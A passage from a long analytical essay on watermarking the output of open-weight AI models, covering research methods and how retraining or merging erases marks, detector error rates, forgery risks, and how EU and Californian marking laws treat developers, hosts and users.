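Defaults matter for open weights too, because many people don't run the model themselves. Mistral says Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill about a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people who use a model this large will do so through a company, which can watermark the output for all its customers. Smaller models run on ordinary laptops, and for these the default in a few popular programs matters more.

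A popular program can't easily use a secret key, however. Anyone could extract a key that every copy shared, and if each copy created its own, nobody else could find the mark. Stable Diffusion's developers chose a mark that anyone could read, which is probably better when the aim is only to tell viewers that a picture is machine-made. Fraudsters would still leave the mark out, but viewers could check for it in pictures from people who had nothing to hide.

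No one knows how many people leave watermarking on when they run a model themselves. Most people probably would if it had no drawbacks for them, as with printer dots. The marks could help platforms label ordinary AI pictures and help developers keep machine-written text out of their training data.

These watermarks could also make unmarked forgeries more convincing, if people come to assume that AI content always carries a mark. Pennycook and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that when some false news headlines carried a warning, readers became slightly more likely to believe the false ones that didn't.

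## Watermarks trained into the weights of open models

Users of an open model can easily leave out a watermark that is added at run time, so researchers have tried to build the mark into the weights instead. A well-known early attempt was Stable Signature, a 2023 method for image generators that is the subject of a chapter in Fernandez's thesis. Generators such as Stable Diffusion first build a compressed version of a picture, which a component called the decoder turns into pixels. Stable Signature retrains the decoder to hide a fixed string of bits in every picture. A developer could give each customer a decoder with a different string, much as studios gave each Academy voter a differently marked screener. In 2024 another group reported that it could remove the string from the model while keeping the quality of the pictures.

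Text has less room for a watermark than images do. A model can imperceptibly shift millions of pixel values in a picture, but a 200-token answer involves only 200 choices, and the preceding text nearly determines many of them.

### Four ways to mark a language model

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a student model can learn a watermark by imitating a marked teacher. The student usually copies the watermark's rule imperfectly, which weakens detection because the detector still tests for the original rule. Xue and colleagues measured this effect on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. A marked text outscored an unmarked one 99% of the time when the teacher wrote the texts, but only 84% of the time when the student did.

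GaussMark, published in 2025, needs no training. The developer adds small random numbers to some of the weights and keeps those numbers as the secret key. To test a text, the detector calculates which changes to the same weights would make the text more probable. It then measures how closely those changes line up with the key:

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the key, σ is the standard deviation of its random numbers, and g is the list of changes. If a person or another model wrote the text without access to the key or the marked model, ψ follows the standard bell curve. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false positive rate of 1%, and a threshold of 4.75 gives one in a million. These rates are averages over all the keys the developer might have drawn, so the developer should still check the rate for the key in use.

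Larger random numbers make GaussMark easier to detect but harm the writing. *MarkTune* starts with small ones and then trains the model further, rewarding it for text that scores highly on the GaussMark test and penalising poor writing. In a test on 200-token continuations of news articles, at a false positive rate of 1%, this raised detection from 71.2% to 98.2% on Llama 2 and from 78.8% to 96.4% on a smaller Qwen model. Another language model scored the writing as slightly better than with GaussMark alone.

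A third approach changes only the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds a fixed secret number to each token's score, so the model favours the same tokens whatever the topic. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead uses a set of green lists, which are lists of tokens to favour, and chooses among them by the meaning of the preceding text. A paraphrase has roughly the same meaning, so it tends to lead to the same lists.

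OpenStamp's detector compares how probable a text is under the marked model and under the original. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more probable under the marked model, the whole text is 1.05²⁰⁰ (about 17,000) times as probable. Bakshi and colleagues detected at least 99% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. After another language model paraphrased the texts, they still detected 91% of those from Llama 2 and 79% of those from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

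The developer has to keep the original weights private, because anyone who had both the original and the marked weights could work out the mark by subtraction. OpenStamp is therefore no use for the many models whose unmarked weights are already public. Its scores also lack GaussMark's guarantee, because typical scores for unmarked text depend on where the text came from. A threshold that suits news articles may produce more false positives on other kinds of text.

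Xue and colleagues train the model and the detector together in a method called OpenMark. The watermarking rule can then change during training to suit what the model can learn, and the detector tests for the resulting rule. They also train the model to resist the kind of weight change most likely to erase the mark. On the same Llama 3 model, OpenMark detected 92% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 84% for the best earlier method they tested.

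### What ordinary changes do to a mark

All these figures describe the model as the developer released it, but users often change open models before running them, usually for reasons unrelated to watermarks. They compress a model to fit a smaller computer, train it on their own documents or combine it with another model.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) made durability against such changes a formal requirement in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* and tested the existing methods against it. They watermarked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and had it write 100 texts of 200 tokens after each change. The table shows the share of those texts that the detectors flagged at a 5% false positive rate.

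| Change to the marked model | Imitation of a teacher | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Half the weights set to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% | Not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Further training on maths, 500 steps | 75% | 69% | 67% |
| Further training on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
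| Further training on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Further training on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Each figure is based on only 100 texts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the pattern is clear. Compression barely affects the watermarks because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, while further training is meant to change that behaviour and gradually removes them. The training figures in the table come from runs that updated all the weights. A cheaper and very common kind of training, which adds a small set of new weights without changing the existing ones, weakened the watermarks less.

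The maths figures somewhat overstate how well the marks survive, because Gloaguen and colleagues trained the model on maths but tested it on general text. When they tested it on maths, detection was much lower. Similarly, after Bakshi and colleagues trained a marked Llama 2 model to follow instructions, they still detected the mark in all of its news texts but in only 70% of its answers to instructions. A mark thus tends to fade fastest in the kind of writing the user retrained the model to do.

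A watermark can survive further training better when the model learns it from more data. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to imitate a watermarked teacher model on about 9 billion tokens, compared with about 40 million in earlier work. After the model had 2,500 steps of further training on maths, they detected the watermark in 81% of its texts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 48% for the standard version. After training on web text, the advantage was smaller, at 63% against 47%. They doubted that the gain was worth the expense on a large model.

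Merging averages the weights of two or more models and takes very little computing. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* that Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. To prepare a watermarked model for merging, they repeatedly mixed it with its unmarked original during training and corrected it until the mixture also carried the watermark. Before any merge, this watermark was about as easy to detect as a standard one. After one common type of merge, it was detected on average 25 percentage points more often than the standard one.

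Further training still weakened the watermark in Scharff and colleagues' models. Training the marked models on maths or German cut the detection rate in that subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%, at a 1% false positive rate. Merging two of the retrained models restored some of the mark. Both descended from the same marked release, and the training had weakened the mark differently in each.

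### How long the newer marks last

Xue and colleagues compared OpenMark with three earlier methods by training the same marked Llama 3 model on maths. At a false positive rate of 5%, OpenMark's true positive rate fell from 0.99 on the unaltered model to 0.70 after 300 steps and 0.37 after 1,500, which is still a modest amount of training. The best earlier method's rate was 0.48 after 300 steps and 0.23 after 1,500. At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenMark's true positive rate was 0.43 after 300 steps and 0.17 after 1,500.

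Training on computer code gave much the same result, with OpenMark at 0.39 after 1,500 steps and the best alternative at 0.30. OpenMark is better than earlier methods, but it delays the watermark's loss more than it prevents it. After 900 steps of training on maths, its detection rate was 0.46, about the same as the best earlier method's after 300.

OpenStamp also looked durable in its developers' tests, outlasting GaussMark and two other methods. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested it separately in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. They detected the watermark in 94.8% of texts from an unaltered Llama 2 model and 85.4% from a Mistral model. After 500 steps of the cheaper kind of training on web text, those rates fell to 28.8% and 11.6%.

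Their test was harder in one respect, because the texts were only 64 tokens long. They also kept the detection threshold fixed. Training lowered the scores, but a marked text still outscored an unmarked one 97.5% of the time on Llama and 93% on Mistral. A developer could recover some of the lost detections by testing longer texts or by lowering the threshold, though a lower threshold would produce more false positives.

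*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports better results for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The watermark depends on particular experts known only to the developer. After 1,000 steps of further training on web text, the detector still found 60.4% of marked texts from one model and 65.5% from another, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate for the imitation method was below 20% on both models, and the rate for a version of GaussMark was below 40%. Most of the loss came in the first 500 steps, and the rate then levelled off. The result matters because many large open models now use a mixture-of-experts design, but nobody appears to have replicated it.

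The published figures for these methods can't be used to rank them, because the tests used different models, text lengths and training data. Each new method also did better than its rivals in a comparison that its own developers chose. The separate test of OpenStamp is a reason to wait for outsiders' results before relying on any of these methods.

### What the "unremovable" result proves

Christ and colleagues call their watermark unremovable, and their proof concerns an attacker who has the marked weights and wants an unmarked model that still writes well.

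The secret numbers are random draws with standard deviation ε, one for each of the n tokens in the vocabulary. One can think of the model's n token settings as a point in a space with n dimensions. Adding the mark moves that point by a distance of about ε√n in a random direction. The attacker sees where the point ended up but not where it started. In a space with so many dimensions, almost any direction the attacker might guess is nearly useless for getting back. Christ and colleagues prove that an attacker who wants to escape the detector has to move the point by a distance on the order of

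εn / √(log n)

which is √(n / log n) times as far as the developer moved it. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is roughly 60 times as far, ignoring constants. They measure quality by distance from the original settings, so a move this long counts as ruining the model.

A second theorem extends the result from weights to text. If a model produces enough distinct tokens, and had a real choice between several words for enough of them, the detector will almost certainly find the mark.

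The proof depends on assumptions about what the attacker doesn't know. Christ and colleagues assume that the attacker's best guess about the original settings is centred on the marked ones, which rules out someone who could train a good model from scratch and so wouldn't need the marked one. The theorem about text also covers only attackers who change the token settings in the last layer and leave the rest of the model alone. Real users can train every layer on large collections of good writing. The theorem doesn't cover such training, so it is consistent with the table above, where detection fell to 24% after 500 steps of training on web text.

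Popular open models have no separate settings for each token in the last layer, so a developer would have to add them to use this mark. Gloaguen and colleagues also conclude that the mark is simple to remove on current designs.

The guarantee is weak for short texts too. The chance of missing a marked text is at most e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε = 0.3 and 100 distinct tokens, the bound is e^(−0.81), or 44%, and most of the answers in the paper's experiments had fewer than that many. The tests with larger values of ε were more encouraging. The strongest attack tested on the weights reduced detection to 50% only when the quality of the writing had fallen to 0 out of 100, from about 60 for the unmarked model.

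Shekhar and colleagues tried to prove a more directly useful result, an upper limit on how often a detector will miss marked text after a given change to the model. The limit was 100% in all eight cases they examined, including the unaltered models. For a compressed Llama model, the detector actually missed 5.2%. The calculation allows for the most damaging change of a given size, and compression is far from that worst case. So far, the formal results are of little use for predicting the effects of changes users actually make.

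### What a flag is worth

When a detector misses more marked texts, its flags also become less reliable. Suppose someone checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 come from an OpenMark model that a user has trained for 1,500 steps. With a true positive rate of 0.37 and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector flags 37 of the 100 marked texts and 45 of the 900 others, so only 37 of its 82 flags (45%) are right. After 300 steps, when the true positive rate is 0.70, it flags 70 marked texts and the same 45 others, so 61% of its flags are right.

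In general, if a share p of the texts is marked, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many of the texts came from the marked model, which the person running the check seldom knows. If only 10 of 1,000 texts came from it, the detector would flag about 4 of them and about 50 of the others, so only 7% of the flags would be right.

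A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 17 marked texts and 9 unmarked ones after 1,500 steps, so 65% of the flags are correct. But it now misses 83 of the 100 marked texts.

These error rates are far too high for accusing a person, though they may be acceptable to a researcher estimating how much of a website is machine-written, who can correct for a known rate of false flags. In the first example, with 100 marked texts in 1,000 and a true positive rate of 0.37, a school would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,400 for 99% of its accusations to be correct. If only 1% of the texts were marked, it would need about 1 in 26,000. The actual limits would be even stricter, because tightening the threshold that far would also lower the true positive rate.

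People also get tested more than once. If the errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 pieces of honest work has an 87% chance of at least one false flag when the false positive rate is 5%, a 33% chance when it is 1%, and a 0.04% chance when it is 1 in 100,000.

It is hard to show that a detector meets such a standard. Shekhar and colleagues saw no false positives in 500 unmarked texts from each model, but calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 0.76%. To be reasonably confident of a rate below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 unmarked texts with no false positives. The texts would also have to resemble those the detector will be used on. Xue and colleagues set their threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on human web text. At that threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 1.06% of other human texts and 1.28% of texts from the unmarked version of the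 same model.

A faded watermark is more useful against someone who publishes a lot. Suppose an account posts 50 texts, all from the model that had 1,500 steps of training. The detector will flag about 18 of them, compared with two or three out of 50 for an account with no marked text. If a platform investigates only accounts with at least 10 flags, it will catch this one more than 99% of the time and wrongly pick out about 1 innocent account in 6,000, again assuming that the errors are independent. Watermarks in the weights could therefore help find networks of fake accounts even when they are too weak to show who wrote a single letter.

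### Forged marks

A correct detection can still lead to the wrong source. Researchers call it spoofing when someone produces text that a detector wrongly attributes to a model or its owner. Spoofing worries companies that run closed models, because a forger could make it look as if their service wrote something vile.

Gloaguen and colleagues consider spoofing less important for open models. Users can get past a downloaded model's safeguards fairly easily, so anyone who wants offensive text with a genuine watermark can have the model write it. This is a fair point about the developer's reputation, since no sensible reader would treat the watermark as the developer's approval. But spoofing can also harm other people. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine statement could circulate a watermarked version of it, and a positive test would then support the claim that a machine had made it up.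 Because the model was downloaded, its developer would have no record of who produced that version.

Marks can also spread to other models without anyone forging them. In an experiment described in *MarkTune*, an unmarked student model learned from a marked teacher of the same design, and its text kept most of the teacher's mark at a similar quality. Fernandez found that language models trained on watermarked text can pick up detectable traces of the watermark. If one company trains its model on another's marked output, a detector may attribute that model's text to the other company. The other company might welcome this as evidence of copying, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know which model wrote a message.

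Detectors seem to rarely mistake one model's watermark for another's by accident. Xue and colleagues marked three models and ran each detector on the output of all three. The detectors flagged between 90.9% and 92.2% of the texts from their own models and between 0.4% and 1.3% of the texts from the others, close to the 1% false positive rate they were set for. Nobody tried to imitate a mark in this test.

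Bakshi and colleagues warn that if a watermark always favours the same tokens, as the one by Christ and colleagues does, outsiders can work it out from the marked text and imitate it. Bakshi and colleagues' own mark varies with the context, which makes this harder. That protection matters less once the marked model is public, because a forger can use the model itself to generate marked text.

Forgery would become more serious if marks identified people. Gloaguen and colleagues set aside the risk of impersonation partly because developers generally release one fixed model, whose mark is the same for everyone. If a hosting platform gave each downloader a differently marked copy, anyone who obtained someone else's copy could produce text with that person's mark, and the platform's records would appear to confirm that the person had produced it.

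## What European and Californian law requires of open models

European and Californian marking laws both took effect on 2 August 2026. No one had yet built into open weights a watermark that reliably survives retraining. Josh Becker, a Californian state senator who co-wrote the state's law, called the shared date unprecedented coordination between the two governments, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

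Both laws put the main duty on whoever offers a generative AI system to others, but they treat the release of model weights differently. Europe puts no marking duty on a developer who publishes only a model, while California will soon bar websites from knowingly offering image, video or audio generators that don't mark their output.

### Who has to mark output in Europe

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or alter sound, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Providers must also give people a way to check for the mark. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.

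A provider is any person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this applies even if the system is free. A provider outside Europe must also comply if people use the system's output in the EU, unless that use was incidental or unforeseeable. The guidelines are not binding, and only the European Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

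The AI Act exempts many systems with free and open-source licences from its other rules, but not from Article 50. Article 50 covers systems, not models, so a developer who publishes only a model for others to build on has no duty to mark anything. Someone who adds a prompt box to the model and offers the result as a free image generator is a provider and must mark every picture.

The boundary is less clear when a developer publishes weights with working code, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion in 2022. The Commission's exception covers only components that do not amount to an AI system, even in part. A developer who supplies everything a user needs to generate pictures could therefore be a provider.

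The guidelines exempt translation, grammar correction and computer code from the marking requirement, but not summaries or rewriting that changes a text's style and meaning.

A provider's marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Commission uses "robust" to mean that a detector still works after both ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks. But providers do not have to use methods that are still experimental, which probably excuses them from embedding text watermarks in a model's weights.

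The Commission also wants detectors that anyone can use, ideally on their own device. Watermark providers may use their own detectors until a common standard exists, but they must make detection available to the people who may see the content. Anthropic and OpenAI limit who can check text, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

The European Commission says that marking under Article 50 should show how someone made the content, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Even if every provider complied, the mark on a forged photograph would not identify the forger.

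### How the code of practice changed

A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups and governments, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

The first draft, from December 2025, suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. This would have made compliance easier for companies that built products on those models. The draft also said that developers of generative models in general should build in machine-readable marking, according to Mondaq.

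The final code, published on 10 June 2026, is weaker on this point. It lets developers who offer models separately from systems join voluntarily, and encourages but does not require them to add marking and detection to the model, as Slaughter and May explain.

The drafters had good technical reasons to avoid a strict rule, because marks in the weights are easily lost. But even a fragile mark would have covered the outputs of people who run a model unchanged and never think about marking.

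The softer rule also leaves more of the work to the companies, many of them small, that build on open models. Article 50 lets them rely on a mark that the model's developer added, but they are still responsible if the mark is inadequate. A company that retrains a marked model would therefore have to test whether the mark survived.

### What signatories promise

For images, video and sound, signatories generally have to use at least two kinds of mark, which PLMJ describes as signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The Commission has not found any single technique that meets the AI Act's standards, according to Paul, Weiss. A watermark can survive a screenshot but can't hold as much detail as metadata.

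Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that signatories need to watermark only text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. This exemption is sensible because detectors are unreliable on short texts. But many fake product reviews and social media posts are under that length, so a company could generate thousands of them without having to watermark any.

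From 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that someone checking a picture does not have to try each company's detector in turn. They can use a common way of sending queries, share a detector, add a publicly readable signpost to the content naming the right detector, or choose another method that works comparably well. A signpost may suit open models best because software can add one without a secret key, but it would also be easy to forge.

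Providers must normally offer detection for free, but those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make unusually heavy use of an expensive detector. Journalists, independent researchers, campaign groups and public authorities always get free, unlimited access.

Signatories also promise to forbid customers and others from removing marks, according to Bristows. The ban goes in their terms of use or acceptable-use policies, so it works much like the restrictions in open-model licences and will probably be just as hard to enforce against strangers. It may also not cover people who run the model without its watermarking software, although a carefully written policy could forbid this too.

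### Who signed, and what a breach could cost

On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers. Signatories that publish open-weight models include Mistral, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Cohere and the image-model developers Black Forest Labs and Bria. Stability AI, Hugging Face and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent are not on the list.

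A company that has not signed may still be complying with the law, but it must justify its own methods, and the Commission says it may face more requests for information. Signing does not prove compliance, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, though it makes compliance easier to show. Signatories also do not necessarily mark the output of their open models. Mistral, for example, leaves marking off by default for customers of its API.

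In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of European public policy, presented signing the code as a continuation of the company's own work. Meta had announced in February 2024 how it would identify and label AI content on its platforms, so it may have had less to change than a company starting from nothing.

A provider that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The maximum fine is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €60,000 for a small company with a turnover of €2 million. National authorities enforce the rule in most cases, but the EU's AI Office does so when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

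### California's hidden disclosures

California created its AI Transparency Act in 2024 through Senate Bill 942. Assembly Bill 853 delayed its start to August 2026 and added duties for websites and camera makers. Senate Bill 1000 rewrote much of the act on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect.

The original Act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed this threshold. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, including a student who puts an image generator online.

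The provider must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video and sound recording that the system creates or alters, apart from minor changes such as cropping. The current text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), requires the disclosure to include:

- the names of the provider and the system, and the system's version
- the date and time
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content

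The disclosure must follow recognised industry standards and be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". The provider must also offer a free tool that checks for it. The tool may reveal personal information only if the person concerned has agreed.

California's marking duty does not cover text. If someone uses a chatbot to write a false news article, the company behind the chatbot has to mark the article under European law but not under Californian law. The company would have to mark a false photograph under both.

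The required date and identifier cause a particular problem for open models because a watermark in the weights is normally the same in every picture. It can identify the model but not when someone used it. The Act allows a disclosure to link to a website that holds the details, but a fixed watermark would link every picture to the same page. Supplying all the required details means marking each picture at run time, a step users can leave out. The Act requires disclosures only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and developers may argue that this excuses them from supplying the missing details.

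SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. Becker argued that visible labels could make people assume that anything without one was authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where something came from. Both concerns are reasonable, but a hidden disclosure helps consumers only if a website or app reads it.

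For this reason, California's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) places duties on social media sites, search engines and other platforms with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, they must look for provenance data in a widely used format, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. A platform that checks an unmarked forgery and finds no provenance data has complied with the law.

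### What hosting platforms may offer

AB 853 also contains the only European or Californian rule aimed at websites that distribute models. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the disclosures the Act requires in its outputs. The rule covers sites that let Californians download a system's source code or weights, even for free (Mayer Brown, 2025).

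SB 1000 did not amend this rule but probably made it much broader. When the legislature passed the rule in 2025, only systems with more than a million monthly users had to include disclosures, so a host could argue that the rule did not affect smaller ones. The Act now covers providers of any size, so a host can no longer make this argument for an image model with few users.

The rule leaves unclear what counts as a compliant download. A developer might publish an image model with software that adds every required disclosure by default but that the user can switch off. The Act requires the disclosure to be hard to remove from the picture but does not expressly require the marking software to be hard to disable, so a host could reasonably argue that the package complies. Regulators might answer that a system does not really place disclosures if every user can turn them off. On that reading,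 hosts could offer few open image models, if any.

Offering weights alone is harder to defend, because the Act treats a site that does so as a hosting platform, even though weights without software cannot add the date to a picture. The rule also makes no exception for older models. Stable Diffusion's example code, for instance, hid text in pictures but did not include the date. A host might have to remove such a model, add newer software to the download, or argue that full compliance is not technically feasible.

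The word "knowingly" gives hosts some protection. Hugging Face can't examine how each model it hosts behaves, but it could ask people who upload image models to declare whether the output carries disclosures, then act on complaints. This would resemble the copyright takedown system and probably have similar results. Responsible developers would comply, and people looking for a model that doesn't mark its output would have to find it on a less prominent site or one outside California's reach.

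The penalty for hosts is also uncertain. Anyone who breaks the Act owes $5,000 for each violation. The Act counts each day as a separate violation for providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but that rule does not mention hosting platforms. A court would have to decide whether a host that offered one unmarked model for a year had committed one violation or many.

### When a licensee removes the marking

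A provider that licenses its system must notify licensees of their duties under the Act. If the provider later learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider must within 72 hours either revoke the license or send a notice.

A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and distributing it, and must report back to the provider. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports doing neither, the provider must notify California's attorney general.

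A developer that discovers a breach at noon on a Monday has until noon on Thursday to send the notice, and the licensee then has until noon on the following Monday. The developer could then refer the case to the attorney general, a week after discovering the breach.

The original Act was stricter. Providers had to require licensees by contract to keep the marking, and had to revoke the licence of anyone they knew had removed it. This was a poor fit for open models because some common open source licences cannot simply be withdrawn. The Apache licence, for example, describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. Sending a notice avoids this problem. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) says the bill updated the licensing rules to fit common licensing practices.

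The procedure will rarely affect someone who downloads a model anonymously. It applies only if the developer knows about the change and can identify who made it, and the Act exempts developers from any duty to monitor or investigate their licensees. A developer who never looks for breaches therefore has nothing to report, and model developers have less reason to look than the programmers who enforced the GPL did.

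SB 1000 also weakened the direct sanction against licensees. As first passed, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* let public lawyers ask a court to stop a licensee who kept using a system after losing the licence. The current text leaves out this provision, so the main sanction for ignoring a notice is the general $5,000 penalty.

### Reactions in California

The committee's analysis, written in June 2026 about an earlier version of SB 1000, recorded no opposition. The state Senate had passed the bill 33 to 1. TechNet, a technology industry group, called the bill a notable improvement but said it still left model developers to police their customers. The group asked for licensees to be directly responsible for their own compliance.

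TechNet's complaint is weaker against the final law, because developers have no duty to look for breaches and a licensee who offers a modified system to the public is probably now a provider with its own duties. TechNet also wanted an exemption for systems sold to businesses, because a developer may not know what its customers generate. The final law has no such general exemption.

The committee did not list any hosting platform by name among the groups whose views it recorded. This is little evidence of what hosts think of the 2027 rule, since SB 1000 did not amend it.

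Disability Rights California raised a concern about people who use an AI voice because conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy prevent them from speaking. A disclosure could present their own words as synthetic, or reveal a disability they wanted to keep private. The legislature gave systems designed mainly as assistive technology an exemption until 2029, with a penalty of $50,000 a day for providers who falsely claim it. From 2029, these people's recordings will also carry the disclosure, along with a statement that the system is assistive technology.

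### One unmarked app under both laws

A hypothetical small firm with a turnover of €2 million downloads an open image model, retrains it on fashion photographs and sells an image app under its own name in Europe and California. The app's pictures carry no metadata or watermark. The table shows the firm's legal position after 1 January 2027.

| Person or company | Europe | California |
|---|---|---|
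| Developer that released only the weights | No duty to mark | Probably a provider, so must supply disclosures as far as technically feasible; must act if it learns of the firm's breach |
| Website that hosts the weights | No duty under Article 50 | Liable if it knowingly offers a system without the disclosures |
| The firm | Liable as the provider of a new system | Probably liable as a provider, and liable as a licensee if it ignores a notice |
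| Customer who makes pictures for fun | No duty to label them | No duty |
| Advertising agency that uses the app to fake a celebrity photograph | Must label the picture visibly | No duty under this Act |
| Large social media site where the picture appears | Encouraged to help users recognise AI content | Must look for provenance data, but will find none |

In Europe, the firm may download and retrain the model without marking anything, because Article 50 does not apply to development work before a product reaches the market. Its liability begins when it launches the app. It is liable whether the model's developer supplied weights without a watermark or the firm's own retraining erased one.

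The firm may risk more money in California than in Europe. The European fine for a company of its size is at most €60,000, and authorities must take a small company's finances into account when they set it. If a Californian court treats the firm as a provider, the penalty is $5,000 a day, or $150,000 for 30 days.

Regulators should be able to prove this case. Anyone can buy the app, generate a picture and look for the marks, just as programmers bought routers and looked for BusyBox. The firm also has a reputation, customers and income to protect, so a letter from a regulator might be enough to make it add the marks.

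### The same model at home

Suppose an anonymous person downloads the same model, retrains it on a laptop and posts unmarked fake photographs of a politician. European law requires professional users to label such pictures, but exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples of exempt use include deepfakes that individuals share on social media.

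California's duties for providers cover only publicly accessible systems, which excludes a program on one person's laptop. That person might still count as a licensee of the original developer. But the developer has to act only against identifiable licensees whose breach it knows about, and the person has to respond only after receiving a notice, so in practice nobody is liable when the program's outputs lack provenance marks.

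The Commission gives the example of deepfakes on a personal Christmas card. The sender does not have to label them, but the provider of the AI system must still mark them. The marking requirement works well when the sender uses a company's website, but not when the sender runs a bare model with home-made software.

It is less certain whether the person at home could count as a provider in Europe. Individuals can be providers, and the exemption for personal use removes only the duties of users, not those of providers. But the Commission's example of someone who becomes a provider by modifying a system is a company that launches the result under its own name. Treating every hobbyist who retrains a model for private use as a provider would go far beyond that example, and regulators would struggle to enforce it.

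Sharing the modified model is different, because publishing a working image generator could make the person a provider under both laws. A Californian host that learned of the missing disclosures would also have to remove the model, which it could do without finding out who uploaded it. Copies already downloaded would still work.

Someone who regularly earns money from the pictures also loses the European exemption and must label deepfakes visibly. Fraud and defamation laws apply whether or not the person earns anything, but investigators would have no mark to help them identify the person.

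## What the cases have in common and where the comparison fails

The table compares the main copy protection cases with the two kinds of watermark for open-weight models.

| Case | Who had the equipment | What the lock or mark did | How long it held | Whom the law reached | What lawful users paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | Viewers | Blocked copying | Under three years | Suppliers of copying programs | No open-source player, no copying for lawful purposes |
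| Region codes | Viewers and game players | Rejected foreign discs | Unrestricted DVD players were openly on sale by 2003 | Sellers of console devices, with mixed results | Discs from abroad would not play |
| AACS discs | Viewers | Blocked copying, with replaceable keys | The first new keys failed before the discs went on sale | Websites that showed a key | Updates for players with revoked keys |
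| SDMI watermark | Listeners | Would have made players reject copied songs | Under three weeks in a public test | Researchers, through a threat | Nothing, because SDMI never launched it |
| Sony BMG's CDs | Buyers | Limited copying | Never stopped file sharing | Sony BMG | Security holes and disabled CD drives |
| Apple's downloads | Listeners | Tied songs to Apple devices | Until the industry dropped it in 2007–2009 | Apple, under pressure from Norway's consumer ombudsman | Songs would not play on rival devices |
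| Denuvo | Game players | Blocked unlicensed copies | From almost no time to many months | People who publish cracks | Activation limits, possibly slower games |
| Film screeners | Award voters | Identified the recipient | Long enough to trace several leaks | Caridi and the man who copied his films | Suspicion over other people's leaks |
| Printer dots | Printer owners | Recorded the printer and the time | Still in use 13 years after EFF decoded them | Unclear, even in Winner's case | Loss of anonymity |
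| Broadcast flag | Viewers | Would have limited sharing of programmes | A court struck it down before it began | Nobody | Nothing |
| Run-time watermark on an open model | Model users | Shows that AI made the output | As long as the user leaves it on | Companies that offer AI systems to others | Possible suspicion of honest work |
| Weight-embedded watermark | Model users | Shows the same without special software | Often fades within 2,500 steps of further training | Companies that offer AI systems to others | Possible suspicion, sometimes slightly worse writing |

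Copy protection failed fastest when it kept many people from something they wanted. Printer tracking dots lasted because most printer owners never noticed them. Legal enforcement worked best against people who had a product to sell or had signed an agreement.

### One break for everyone

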